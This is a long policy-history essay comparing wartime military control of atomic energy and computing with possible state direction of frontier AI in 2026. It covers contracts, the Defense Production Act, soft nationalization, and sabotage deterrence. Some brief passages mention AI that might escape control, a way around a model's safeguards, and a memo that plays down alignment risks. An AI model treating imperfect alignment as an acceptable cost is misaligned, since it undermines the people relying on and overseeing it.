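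Another case supported Perrow's warning about backups. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could confirm whether silence from the base meant an attack or a broken communications link. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed several miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. There was no nuclear explosion. If a nuclear explosion had destroyed the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both the base and the bomber, much as they would have in a Soviet attack.

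Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained this history better. He also found that military discipline could discourage learning, because units hid mistakes to protect their reputations and commanders accepted reassuring explanations. La Porte replied in 1994 that his group had never claimed good organization could eliminate accidents, only that some organizations did much better than expected. He also objected to treating the two bodies of work as rival theories.

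Much of the disagreement is over whether a near miss counts as a success or a failure. The officer on the runway can be cited as proof that people catch errors, or as proof that only luck prevented a disaster. The organization's response afterward is more informative, because a unit that conceals a near miss will probably face the same fault again. Sagan's evidence and the Navy's record are easier to reconcile than the two theories are, because ordinary military discipline gave officers reasons to hide faults, while Rickover built a way for reports to bypass those officers.

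### Which conditions predict safe work?

In these cases, the best predictor of safety is whether someone who understands the hazard and is not responsible for the schedule can stop the work. Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE both gave people that power. The *Thresher*'s shipyard did not, and nobody used such a power to stop Slotin's experiment. Civilian status was not a substitute, since Los Alamos had civilian scientists and the AEC had civilian commissioners. The people doing the work also need to know about the hazard, because a worker at Oak Ridge could hardly object to a container whose danger was secret.

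Long tenure and fault reporting help most when people repeat the same operation many times. They would have been less useful to Oppenheimer's group in 1942, which faced a hazard that no earlier failure could have warned them about. Bravo's planners had one earlier test to learn from, but they drew the wrong lesson. When nobody has done the work before, independent review has to make up for the missing experience.

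Secrecy does not rule out such a review. In September 1952, less than two months before the Mike test, the test's scientific leaders met in Chicago with oceanographers from the Scripps Institution and soil engineers from Harvard. Kunkle and Ristvet describe how the group considered whether the explosion might cause an underwater landslide and a tsunami. The group judged the chance too small to require major changes but recommended precautions, including warnings to populated areas if necessary. In 1942, physicists at MIT's Radiation Laboratory already worked under wartime secrecy rules, and a few of them could have checked Teller's calculation in the same way.

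## How much military control survived the end of the war?

The Army kept running the atomic plants and laboratories for sixteen months after Japan surrendered, because the country had no law on who should run them in peacetime. In the same period, many of the engineers who had built wartime computing machines left for universities and private firms. Twenty years later the US government still controlled everything needed to make a nuclear weapon, but a civilian agency had taken over the plants. Businesses were doing most of the country's computing by then, although the armed services had paid for much of the early computer industry.

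### Two bills for atomic energy

The War Department drafted the first bill, known as May-Johnson, and on 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. It gave sweeping powers to a part-time commission and allowed military officers to hold senior posts. Groves, Bush and Conant testified that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power, according to Gosling. Oppenheimer and Fermi found the bill acceptable, but many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected to it because they wanted to exchange research freely again and expected it to keep the Army in charge.

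According to the American Physical Society, the four main Manhattan Project sites had agreed by the end of October to send scientists to Washington to meet senators three times a week. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. On 20 December Brien McMahon, a senator from Connecticut, introduced a substitute that gave control to full-time civilian commissioners and encouraged the spread of scientific information. Groves thought that the substitute had weak security provisions and gave the military too small a role. He also expected full-time posts to deter the most eminent candidates.

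Secrecy divided the two sides as much as military status did, since Bush and Conant were themselves civilians. The scientists lost ground on secrecy after the press reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada in February 1946. Congress then added harsh penalties for revealing nuclear secrets, along with a Military Liaison Committee to advise the new commission. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and its secrecy clause still applies.

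### What the civilian commission took over

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the plants, laboratories, contracts and weapons stockpile on 1 January 1947. That spring the stockpile probably amounted to parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled. The Act also made the commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. A company could not build a power reactor, even with its own money. The transfer made little difference at first to the people who worked at the old Manhattan Project sites, according to the Department of Energy's *AEC and control of nuclear weapons*.

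The armed forces kept considerable influence over nuclear weapons under civilian control. In its first report, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) described arrangements to leave functions "essentially military in character" under military jurisdiction. Groves took command of a new joint unit that trained crews to assemble and handle bombs. The commission had to keep the Military Liaison Committee informed about weapons work. The committee could not overrule the commission, but the heads of the service departments could take the committee's objections to the president. The armed forces were also the only customer for the commission's main product, so their requirements largely determined how much the plants made, subject to the president's approval.

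The struggle over custody of nuclear weapons continued after the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act let the president direct the Atomic Energy Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, but Truman refused when the services asked him for the stockpile in July 1948. According to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the commission kept almost all the weapons during his presidency because of fears that the military might use them prematurely. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the services held nearly every weapon but still needed presidential authority to use one.

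The armed services gained custody of the bomb after the war, during a second emergency. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the Korean War began ten months later. These events came too soon after the war to show whether emergency control lapses by itself. The part of wartime control that survived was the government's monopoly, which Congress had written into law and later presidents could use without asking for new powers.

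### The Navy keeps its codebreakers

Computing had no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. In 1945 the Navy offered its codebreaking engineers civil service jobs, but they refused. National Cash Register, whose laboratory the Navy had taken over during the war, wanted to go back to selling office machines. *Military Roots* describes how the Navy then encouraged two of its reserve officers to start a company, Engineering Research Associates (ERA). Seventeen companies declined to invest before a backer with Navy connections came forward, and the Navy bent its rules to award contracts without competition.

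In December 1950 Engineering Research Associates (ERA) delivered Atlas, a general-purpose computer for codebreaking. A year later the company had permission to sell a commercial version. It built only one, but including government orders, ERA accounted for an estimated 80 percent of the value of computers sold in the United States through 1952. The Navy kept its supply of secret machines by giving up its exclusive claim to ERA's people and some of the company's technology.

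The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which the Navy established in 1946 with Congress's approval, paid for more open work. Bush supported it on the understanding that it was largely a stopgap until the country had a civilian science foundation. Truman vetoed the first bill to create a foundation in 1947 in a dispute over who would control it. By the end of 1948, ONR was funding about 40 percent of American basic research. The National Science Foundation opened in 1950 but funded little computing research for years because universities did not yet treat computing as a separate discipline.

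Another possible civilian patron, the National Bureau of Standards, built one of the first American stored-program computers. It lost about half its budget in the year after a political dispute over its tests of a battery additive. The armed services remained the main patrons of computing partly because civilian agencies began funding it late or lost their own funding.

Military money often came with few restrictions. The Army and Navy helped pay for von Neumann's computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. His group published the design, although publishing an equivalent report on bomb design would have been a serious crime. Engineers built copies in Sweden, Israel and Australia, and also in Moscow.

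### Whirlwind and SAGE

Whirlwind began in 1944 as a Navy flight simulator at MIT, with a budget of $875,000. Its leader, Jay Forrester, soon wanted a general-purpose digital computer that could respond to events in real time. Costs rose, and the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which had inherited the project, began to resist.

The sources differ on Whirlwind's share of ONR's mathematics budget. *Military Roots* gives about 80 percent in fiscal 1949, while the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, gives nearly 65 percent. The first figure is based on the almost $1.5 million that MIT requested. ONR granted $1.2 million, about four fifths of the request, which would reduce the share to about 64 percent, so the second figure probably describes what MIT received.

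In 1950 a review panel concluded that Whirlwind had no suitable mission. The Soviet bomb led to one in air defense. George Valley, an MIT physicist who advised the Air Force on the subject, realized that a real-time computer could track approaching bombers, and the Air Force took over most of Whirlwind's funding. The project became the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. Radar stations sent data over telephone lines to 23 centers, where computers displayed aircraft positions on screens so that operators could identify the aircraft.

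The last SAGE center opened in 1963. By then long-range missiles, which SAGE could not stop, had replaced bombers as the main threat. Estimates of the system's total cost run from $8 billion to $12 billion, several times the cost of the Manhattan Project after adjusting for inflation.

The Air Force chose the mission but left much of the design to the engineers. One engineer recalled using money set aside for advanced research to build a large new memory without asking the steering committee. Whirlwind's magnetic-core memory, which stored each bit in a tiny magnetized ring, became standard in commercial computers. MIT earned $25 million in royalties from nongovernment sales, more than the $17.4 million the Navy and Air Force had spent on Whirlwind.

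People trained on military projects were also free to leave. The nonprofit company that wrote SAGE's software had trained more than 10,000 employees by 1963, and 6,000 of them had moved to other businesses. Its policy was not to match higher salary offers, because it considered training programmers for other employers part of its job.

### How the government's share shrank

IBM built 56 computers for SAGE, earned more than $500 million from them, and had 7,000 to 8,000 employees on the project at its peak. Military demand also led to IBM's first true electronic computer, the 701. When the Korean War began, IBM surveyed government needs and paid to develop the machine, which it called the Defense Calculator, expecting government orders. It built nineteen 701s. By contrast, it shipped more than 12,000 of the 1401, a small business computer, after 1958.

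*The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research* traces the federal share of research and development at companies that made computers. Its author, the economist Flamm, also wrote *Military Roots*.

| Period | Federal share of computer makers' R&D |
|---|---|
| 1950s | About 60% |
| Mid-1960s | About 33% |
| 1975 | 22% |
| 1980 | 13% |
| Mid-1980s | 15% |
| 1990 | 6% |
| 1997 | 0.4% |

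These figures include civilian agencies such as the AEC, so the military share was smaller. They are also averages, and the government's share varied widely by company. In 1963 the government paid for 35 percent of computing R&D at IBM and 50 percent at Burroughs, while Honeywell and RCA paid for most of their own.

Commercial growth explains much of the decline but not all of it. The National Research Council gives total R&D by makers of office and computing equipment as $2.22 billion in 1975, 22 percent of it federal, and $3.21 billion in 1979, 8 percent of it federal. The government's contribution therefore fell from about $490 million to about $260 million. If it had stayed at $490 million while private spending grew as it did, the federal share would still have dropped to 14 percent. Growth in private spending accounts for a little more than half of the fall in those four years, and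 cuts account for the rest. (The annual figures are rough, as the gap between 8 percent for 1979 and Flamm's 13 percent for 1980 suggests.)

The military kept some influence over what researchers studied long after it had lost its influence over what companies sold. In the early 1980s, the federal government still paid for about 40 percent of research, not counting development, which turns known ideas into products and takes up most corporate R&D budgets. The Defense Department supplied about 60 percent of federal money for computer science research between 1976 and 1995.

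The same reversal happened across American industry. The federal government funded nearly two thirds of the nation's R&D in 1957 and funds less than a fifth today, according to War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026). The shift away from the military may have been especially easy in computing because its leading firms already had civilian customers. *Computing the American Way* traces IBM, Burroughs, NCR and Remington Rand to the office-machine trade of the late nineteenth century. These firms could offer computers to banks that had been buying their tabulators or adding machines for decades.

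### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

The Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, later called DARPA, in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its computing office opened in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted computers to work interactively with people. His superiors mostly left him alone. The office's projects of the 1960s and 1970s contributed to computer graphics, time-sharing (which lets many people use one computer at once), and the network that preceded the internet.

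In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing program, a more tightly planned effort to produce machine intelligence. Spending on the program exceeded $1 billion over ten years, according to Salisbury (2020), *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*. DARPA planned to improve chips, parallel processors (many processors working on a problem at once) and AI software together, with each advance supporting the next. Japan had announced its own AI computer program in 1982, which helped DARPA win political support.

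DARPA's leaders disagreed about how to organize the work. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to develop general technology and let uses follow. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted particular military products to drive the technology's development. Congress made funding conditional on concrete objectives and milestones, which favored Cooper's approach. Planners linked machine vision to a self-driving land vehicle, speech recognition to an assistant for pilots, and language processing to a system for managing battles. Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, would support all three.

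Strategic Computing's schedule required breakthroughs to arrive on time, and a delay in one area could hold up the others. Researchers made progress on narrow tasks but could not transfer it to other tasks. For example, a vision system for steering a vehicle did not work for manufacturing. In 1985 the computing office's new head, Saul Amarel, narrowed the program to specific military uses. He thought the general AI goal had been too ambitious from the start. Congress then cut $47.5 million from DARPA's budget. When wider cuts followed, President Reagan protected his missile defense program but not Strategic Computing. The original AI goals had disappeared by 1990.

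Flamm writes that DARPA's program sank "with barely a ripple." Salisbury also calls it a failure overall but credits it with speech and language technology that passed into military and commercial use. Her account is more useful for judging military direction because it separates what worked from what did not. The speech researchers succeeded even though DARPA had tied their work to weapons systems as closely as it had machine vision. Japan's program, under a civilian trade ministry, also fell well short of its AI goals. Military sponsorship therefore cannot be the main reason general AI did not appear in the 1980s.

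The demand for military products did more harm to the planning, because it led DARPA to promise dates and applications for Strategic Computing before anyone knew whether the methods would work. The Manhattan Project had also planned its research around a weapon, but it had strong evidence that a bomb was possible and enough money to pursue several routes to it. Licklider's office had faced a more open problem and let researchers change direction. Strategic Computing's research was as uncertain as Licklider's, but its schedule was closer to the Army's construction schedule, and it had no wartime priority to protect its budget.

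### Buyers, uses and materials

A computer company that displeased the military could look for another customer, but a company that made bomb parts had no other customer in the United States, and selling abroad would have been a crime. In 1948 Eckert and Mauchly's computer firm failed a security clearance and lost its chance at several important government contracts. The two men later received clearance, and the firm, by then part of Remington Rand, eventually built 46 UNIVACs, the first for the Census Bureau.

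Civilian uses widened this difference, but they were not enough to free a technology from state control. Electricity companies wanted nuclear reactors in the 1950s, much as airlines wanted reservation computers. Airlines could order the computers from IBM, which drew on its SAGE experience to build the SABRE reservation system for American Airlines. Electricity companies had to wait until 1954 for Congress to allow private reactors under license, and the government still owned the fuel for another ten years.

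The government could enforce its rules on nuclear work by controlling the fuel, because enriched uranium came from a few enormous plants that it already owned. Computer makers, by contrast, bought vacuum tubes, and later transistors, from companies that also supplied radio and telephone makers, so no agency could have controlled computing by guarding a few sites. Much of the essential design knowledge was also already in print.

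Supercomputers help separate these causes, since they had few buyers but used no restricted material. Government agencies dominated the market for the fastest machines for decades, and the nuclear weapons laboratories strongly influenced their design. In 1955 the laboratory at Livermore, California, set such demanding specifications for a new machine that bidders had to use transistors instead of tubes. A few powerful buyers could set an industry's technical priorities without owning it or controlling its supplies. They had much less power over who else used the results. In the mid-1960s the US government stopped France's nuclear weapons program from buying advanced American computers, but Control Data sold its 6600, then the fastest computer in the world, to the European physics laboratory CERN.

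## Is AI today enough like physics and computing in 1940 for the comparison to hold?

At the start of 1940, the American government funded little of the research it would later take over. The Army and Navy gave the fission physicists $6,000 in February. In April, the Rockefeller Foundation gave the University of California $1.15 million toward a single cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles. By mid-1943, the government was the main funder of both nuclear physics and electronic computing, and the only customer for the bomb.

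Private organizations also pay for AI today, but on a larger scale. In 1940 they paid for laboratory equipment, and in 2026 they pay for the industrial plant as well. The table therefore compares AI with fission research as it was before and after the Army took over.

| Lever | Fission research, 1940 | Bomb project, mid-1943 | American frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Mostly universities and foundations | The Army | Companies and their investors; the Pentagon is a small customer |
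| Priorities | Physicists chose most of their own problems | A policy committee under Bush, with Groves as its executive | Companies |
| People | Universities hired them | Civilian employers hired most of them, subject to Army clearance | Companies hire them; only classified work needs clearance |
| Publication | Physicists, by voluntary agreement | Army censors | Companies, with some government review of new models |
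| Custody | Universities | The Army | Companies and cloud providers, with copies on government networks |

### Eighteen Manhattan Projects a year

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Ord puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project at $1.83 billion, and Gosling puts it at $2.2 billion. American consumer prices are now roughly eighteen times what they were in 1945, so those totals come to about $33 billion and $40 billion in today's money. The four companies planned to spend between 18 and 22 times that much in one year.

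Adjusting for inflation understates how large the bomb project was for its time, because the American economy has grown much faster than prices. In 1944, its most expensive year, the project took about 0.38 percent of GDP. If American GDP is now about $32 trillion, $725 billion is nearly 2.3 percent, or six times that share. Some of the money goes to warehouses, ordinary cloud services and buildings abroad, but if only half paid for AI in the United States, the share would still be three times the bomb project's.

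The Pentagon's spending on these companies' models is tiny by comparison. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. If the department spent all $800 million in a single year, that would be about one nine-hundredth of the four large companies' planned investment. The two groups of companies overlap only partly, so the ratio compares the scale of spending and doesn't show how much any company depends on military money.

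This difference matters because the Army probably took over the bomb project mainly because it required building enormous plants. AI companies already build their own large facilities. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, a CSIS paper that argues for a larger Army role, describes xAI building gigawatt-scale power supplies near Memphis for clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. The paper's proposals are correspondingly modest. It predicts that much of the construction will be commercial and suggests that Army Reserve and National Guard units could help in short surges.

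### What the Pentagon buys

The 2025 contracts were for adapting existing models to military tasks. The CDAO called this a "commercial-first approach" and wanted "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own. It did not ask the companies to stop other work or to design their next models around military needs.

The Department of War (2026) set out a more ambitious policy in a memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and to treat obstacles such as slow security approvals as if the country were at war. Seven projects were to set the pace, including one on swarms and one on software agents for planning battles. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend.

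The memorandum has the urgency of Groves's Manhattan Project, but the economics are different. It relies on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into AI, and one of its headings is "Competition > Centralized Planning." A main condition of future purchases is that suppliers can deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. The department is therefore a customer trying to keep up with what the public already has, whereas the Army had the bomb before the public knew that anyone was building one.

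The public does not always get new models first, however. The Cairo Review describes a presidential order of June 2026 under which companies can choose to give the government access to some models 30 days before release. It also cites reports that the National Security Agency, which breaks codes and protects government networks, was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks while Anthropic was withholding the model from general release. The agency had early access, but Anthropic had decided to build the model and chose who else could have it.

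Most military use of these models is more ordinary. GenAI.mil, one of the seven projects, offers commercial chatbots to the department's three million military and civilian personnel. It launched in late 2025 and has expanded beyond Google's Gemini to ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). According to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, the new tools handle sensitive but unclassified material for tasks such as planning, logistics and administration. The department said adding Grok would also help it avoid depending on a single supplier.

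About 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil by the end of August. Less than a month later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure, citing a senior official. Either use jumped when the new chatbots arrived or the department counted differently. Both figures show how widely the armed forces have adopted AI, not how far they direct its development. Millions of soldiers carried Army radios in the 1940s, but the Army did not direct the whole radio industry.

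### New commands and committees

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots. A four-star officer would lead it, according to the Financial Express, and it would join eleven existing combatant commands. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that it would have "service-like authorities" but would not exist for about a year. American combatant commands normally fight with forces that the Army, Navy and other services train and equip, so these authorities could give the new command more say over what it buys.

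Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of the command. The plan could make the Pentagon a much larger and more coherent buyer of military AI. But it covers machines for the battlefield, and nothing announced so far would let the command choose what OpenAI or Google trains next.

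A second new body, the Super Intelligence Force, is closer to the companies. President Trump announced it on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on artificial intelligence, which his administration now prefers to call "super intelligence." Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, reproduces the announcement. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. They have 120 days to report on the technology's risks and how the federal government should respond.

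The White House had not published the force's powers when UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* summarized press reports on its charter. According to those reports, Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are also members, and the group may consider a law requiring AI companies to tell the government about security breaches. Its areas of concern include biosafety, water, energy and finance, most of which belong to civilian departments. The Justice Department has since announced a task force to coordinate prosecutions and handle its dealings with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

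On paper, an intelligence chief and a Pentagon official help coordinate AI policy, but neither controls the industry's money, staff or machines. That is little reason for comfort or alarm. Roosevelt's Uranium Committee of 1939 had a civilian chairman, two officers and almost no budget, yet within three years the Army was building the bomb plants. Observers could have learned very little from the committee's membership about who would be in charge later.

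### Fusion and steering in China

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of linking civilian and defense industry so that they can share technology, people and facilities. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. In 2017 the Communist Party set up a central commission for it, with Xi as chairman, and the government's AI plan also called for it. American officials often say the policy entitles the Chinese military to anything a private laboratory invents. If they are right, the military directs AI much more in China than in the United States.

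The evidence for such a strong claim is mixed. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University used Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 to identify 273 suppliers of AI equipment, most of them private technology companies founded after 2010. The Chinese military was therefore buying from many companies other than the old state-owned arms makers. But the Pentagon also buys from private companies, including OpenAI and xAI, and purchases alone do not show that military officers decide what a company researches.

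In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai warned against treating an unfinished plan as if it had already been carried out. They noted that Chinese planners were partly trying to copy American practice and that bureaucratic barriers still separated the military from private companies. Both studies predate the current generation of models, so the military and companies may work together more closely now.

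The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering." Officials can already influence companies through party channels, data rules, model registration, the allocation of computing power and partnerships with state-owned firms, so they have less reason than American officials to seize a laboratory. Seizing one would also be risky, because China's leading developers depend on young engineers, open research and commercial customers. A company that answered mainly to a ministry might fall behind however much computing power it received.

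The Chinese state clearly has more control over priorities and people than the American state does. But much of that control lies with the Party and civilian regulators, and the Soviet bomb project showed that a powerful state can direct secret work through bodies other than its army. Custody is weaker in China than the policy's name suggests, because several of the country's best developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. To create a Chinese Los Alamos, the government would have to end that practice and give up much of the influence that free Chinese models have gained abroad.

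### Does the United States need a project of its own?

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan-style program to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress, MeriTalk reported. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental task. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the world's balance of power. If AGI would do that, the US would risk its security by waiting to see whether private companies build it before China does.

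Despite its name, the proposal resembled the OSRD's contracts more than the Manhattan District under Groves. The commission wanted multiyear contracts and money for AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating, DX, for AI equipment. The companies would keep their staff and models. Critics replied that the commission had given little evidence that China was racing to AGI. The political timing was also poor. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, but it also noted a new administration and a Congress with little wish to regulate AI.

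Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay on AI's future. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued mainly that AI much more capable than people would be decisive in war, and that a start-up could not protect such a system from Chinese spies and should not have sole command of it. He thought the companies might join the government in a venture like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not insist on government ownership.

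Aschenbrenner's deadline has not arrived, so his forecast cannot yet be refuted, but events have partly matched it. He expected worldwide AI investment of roughly $500 billion in 2026, and four companies alone planned more capital spending than that, though not all of it was for AI. Intelligence agencies have obtained early access to powerful models. In mid-2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 over what Anthropic described as a limited way around the model's safeguards. Aschenbrenner's critics might have thought such direct intervention in a private company's release unlikely.

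But the companies have not merged their research, and no government body runs it. The closest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created in November 2025, explicitly comparing it to the Manhattan Project. It belongs to the civilian Department of Energy and aims to apply AI to scientific research. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance, at the signing of an industry accord in September 2026, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Private investment on the scale Aschenbrenner foresaw may have made his project less likely, since the government can use the results without paying for the facilities.

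Soft nationalization, in which state control grows gradually without state ownership, explains this record better so far. Its proponents argue that officials can meet their security needs through inspections, contracts, licenses and limits on customers, at much less cost than a takeover. A takeover would remove the competition that has kept American companies ahead. It would also be difficult, because laboratories such as Google's are part of far larger businesses that rely on the same models and machines.

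The Cairo Review divides the process into stages. The government first monitors companies through testing and reports. It then requires its permission for some training runs or releases, and later brings the companies into classified development, with priority access to hardware and power. American policy is mostly at the first stage, though the Fable 5 restriction is an improvised example of the second. The review expects companies to end up as something like the defense industry, privately owned but closely tied to the state.

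Almost any contact between a company and the government can count as evidence for this position. For it to be useful as a forecast, its supporters should also specify what would count against it. One example is the June order, which kept pre-release testing voluntary and rejected a licensing system. Another is a company's freedom to refuse military terms, which is why the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over such terms attracted so much attention. American policy in 2026 has moved both toward and away from government control, and its direction is less certain than the word "nationalization" implies.

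### Would a project provoke China?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, made the most developed strategic case against a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that supporters of such a project assume rivals will not interfere. If Chinese leaders believed an American project would give the United States lasting dominance, or might produce AI it could not control, they would have strong reasons to stop it. They could begin with spying and cyberattacks on training runs and, in the extreme case, attack the data centers, which would be hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling.

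The three writers expect the threat of sabotage to restrain every major power, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They recommend preparing for it, keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and building up domestic chip production. The Pentagon seems to worry mainly about moving too slowly. The January memorandum uses the word "race," and the department opposes a slowdown, which its top AI official called "unilateral disarmament," Graham reports.

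Wartime history gives this warning only partial support. Soviet leaders knew about the Manhattan Project and responded by spying on it and later building their own bomb. They did not try to destroy Oak Ridge, but they were then American allies and had no practical way to attack it. A closer precedent is the Norwegian plant that supplied German heavy water. The Allies sabotaged it repeatedly because they feared what Germany might build, before they knew how little the German program had achieved.

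A further difficulty is that a private data center is as visible and vulnerable as a government one, so if Chinese leaders feared American AI enough to attack it, they might not wait for the Pentagon to take charge. But a government project would also signal intent. A company can plausibly say that it is building products for customers around the world, while a secret program under a general could not, and Chinese planners would probably assume the worst about it.

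Gibbons objects to the thinking behind such projects. She argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy on command and control, on safety, and through the Manhattan Project comparison itself. She does find a real likeness in command and control. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that could eventually contribute to great harm.

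But the harm from a released model comes later, when many other people use it for their own purposes. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of public release, so procedures for restraining one person with a launch code would do little to restrain millions of users. Gibbons's objection is strongest against copying nuclear institutions directly. It is weaker against using the 1940s to study who gains authority in an emergency, since that depends more on who has the money, sites and experts than on how a weapon does its damage.

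### Differences of degree and of kind

The private ownership of AI companies is probably the least important difference, though people mention it most often. DuPont and Union Carbide, which ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, remained private throughout the Manhattan Project, and the Army still decided what they made for it. A defense ministry could direct AI companies in the same way. Their wealth would make them harder to bargain with than DuPont, but it would affect the terms of a contract more than whether one could be reached.

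The precedent also largely holds even though AI is not itself a weapon. ENIAC was not a weapon either, yet the Army paid for it and weapons designers were its first users. ENIAC and SAGE are therefore at least as useful as Los Alamos for understanding what military direction of AI might look like. In both projects, the military chose the main task, while engineers made most of the design decisions and later sold what they had learned.

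Private investment is a more serious problem for the comparison. The bomb's scientists needed the Army to provide sites, factories and materials. AI companies already have most of these, so a government that took over the companies would gain authority but add little that they lack. The most likely exceptions are power and chips, because companies compete for both and the government could use a priority rating to put one project ahead of the rest.

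Civilian demand also weakens the comparison with the bomb. Until 1945 nobody outside the project was using enriched uranium, so the Army could take all of it without closing any businesses. A defense ministry that claimed most of its country's AI computing power would be taking it from companies and public services that use it every day. The United States did stop making civilian cars in 1942, which shows that governments can impose losses like this in wartime, but also that they need a reason most of the public accepts.

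The military can direct AI more easily today than it could direct physics and computing in 1940. In 1942 the Army had to create a district, a security system and a set of contractors for an industry that did not yet exist. Today the Pentagon already has contracts with the leading AI companies, secure networks that run their models and a large workforce that uses them. An official who wanted more authority over AI could start by amending a contract.

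A small number of companies own most of the chip clusters that can train the most capable AI models, whereas early computer makers could buy vacuum tubes from many suppliers. In this respect, frontier AI is closer to enriched uranium than to the computers of the 1950s. The Cairo Review reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted officials to the problem with Fable 5, and suggests that cloud providers may become regulators of a sort. A government that could give orders to a few cloud companies would control most frontier AI without owning any of it, though it could not recall models that developers have already published.

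## What powers does a defense ministry have over AI companies?

A government needs legal authority to give orders to the owners of the largest chip clusters. American presidents could try several laws, most of which Congress wrote with steel, uranium or patents in mind. In February 2026 the Department of War threatened Anthropic with one of them, the Defense Production Act, and then penalized the company under two others. The resulting lawsuits were still pending in late November.

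### From plant seizures to the steel case

During the Second World War, the president could seize an American manufacturer's plant if the company refused to give military orders priority. In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, Roosevelt sent soldiers to reopen an aircraft factory in Inglewood, California, that had been closed by a strike. The head of the draft system told local boards to reconsider the deferments of men who had stopped work. In April 1944, soldiers carried Sewell Avery, chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office because he would not obey a government labor order. Owners kept legal title to seized plants, and the same managers usually went on running them.

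In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him, 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that only Congress could authorize the taking of private property to keep production going. Congress had rejected a proposal in 1947 to give presidents that power in labor disputes.

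Judges still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion in *Youngstown*. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. The ruling therefore doesn't rule out seizures that Congress has authorized. Truman lost partly because he had bypassed existing laws' seizure procedures, which his lawyers considered too slow.

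One of those procedures lapsed in 1953, but Congress has kept others. In wartime, or when war is imminent, the president can order military supplies through the head of any department and seize a plant if its owner refuses to provide them. No court has decided whether a data center that trains AI models counts as a plant for this purpose.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The DPA works mainly through rated orders like those of the Second World War. The Pentagon marks a contract with one of two ratings, DO or the higher DX. The supplier must accept the order and pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so one contract can change production priorities throughout a supply chain. Anyone who willfully disobeys risks a fine or up to a year in prison. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities directly. A rated order could give a military buyer priority for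 chips and probably for rented computing time, since the Act covers services.

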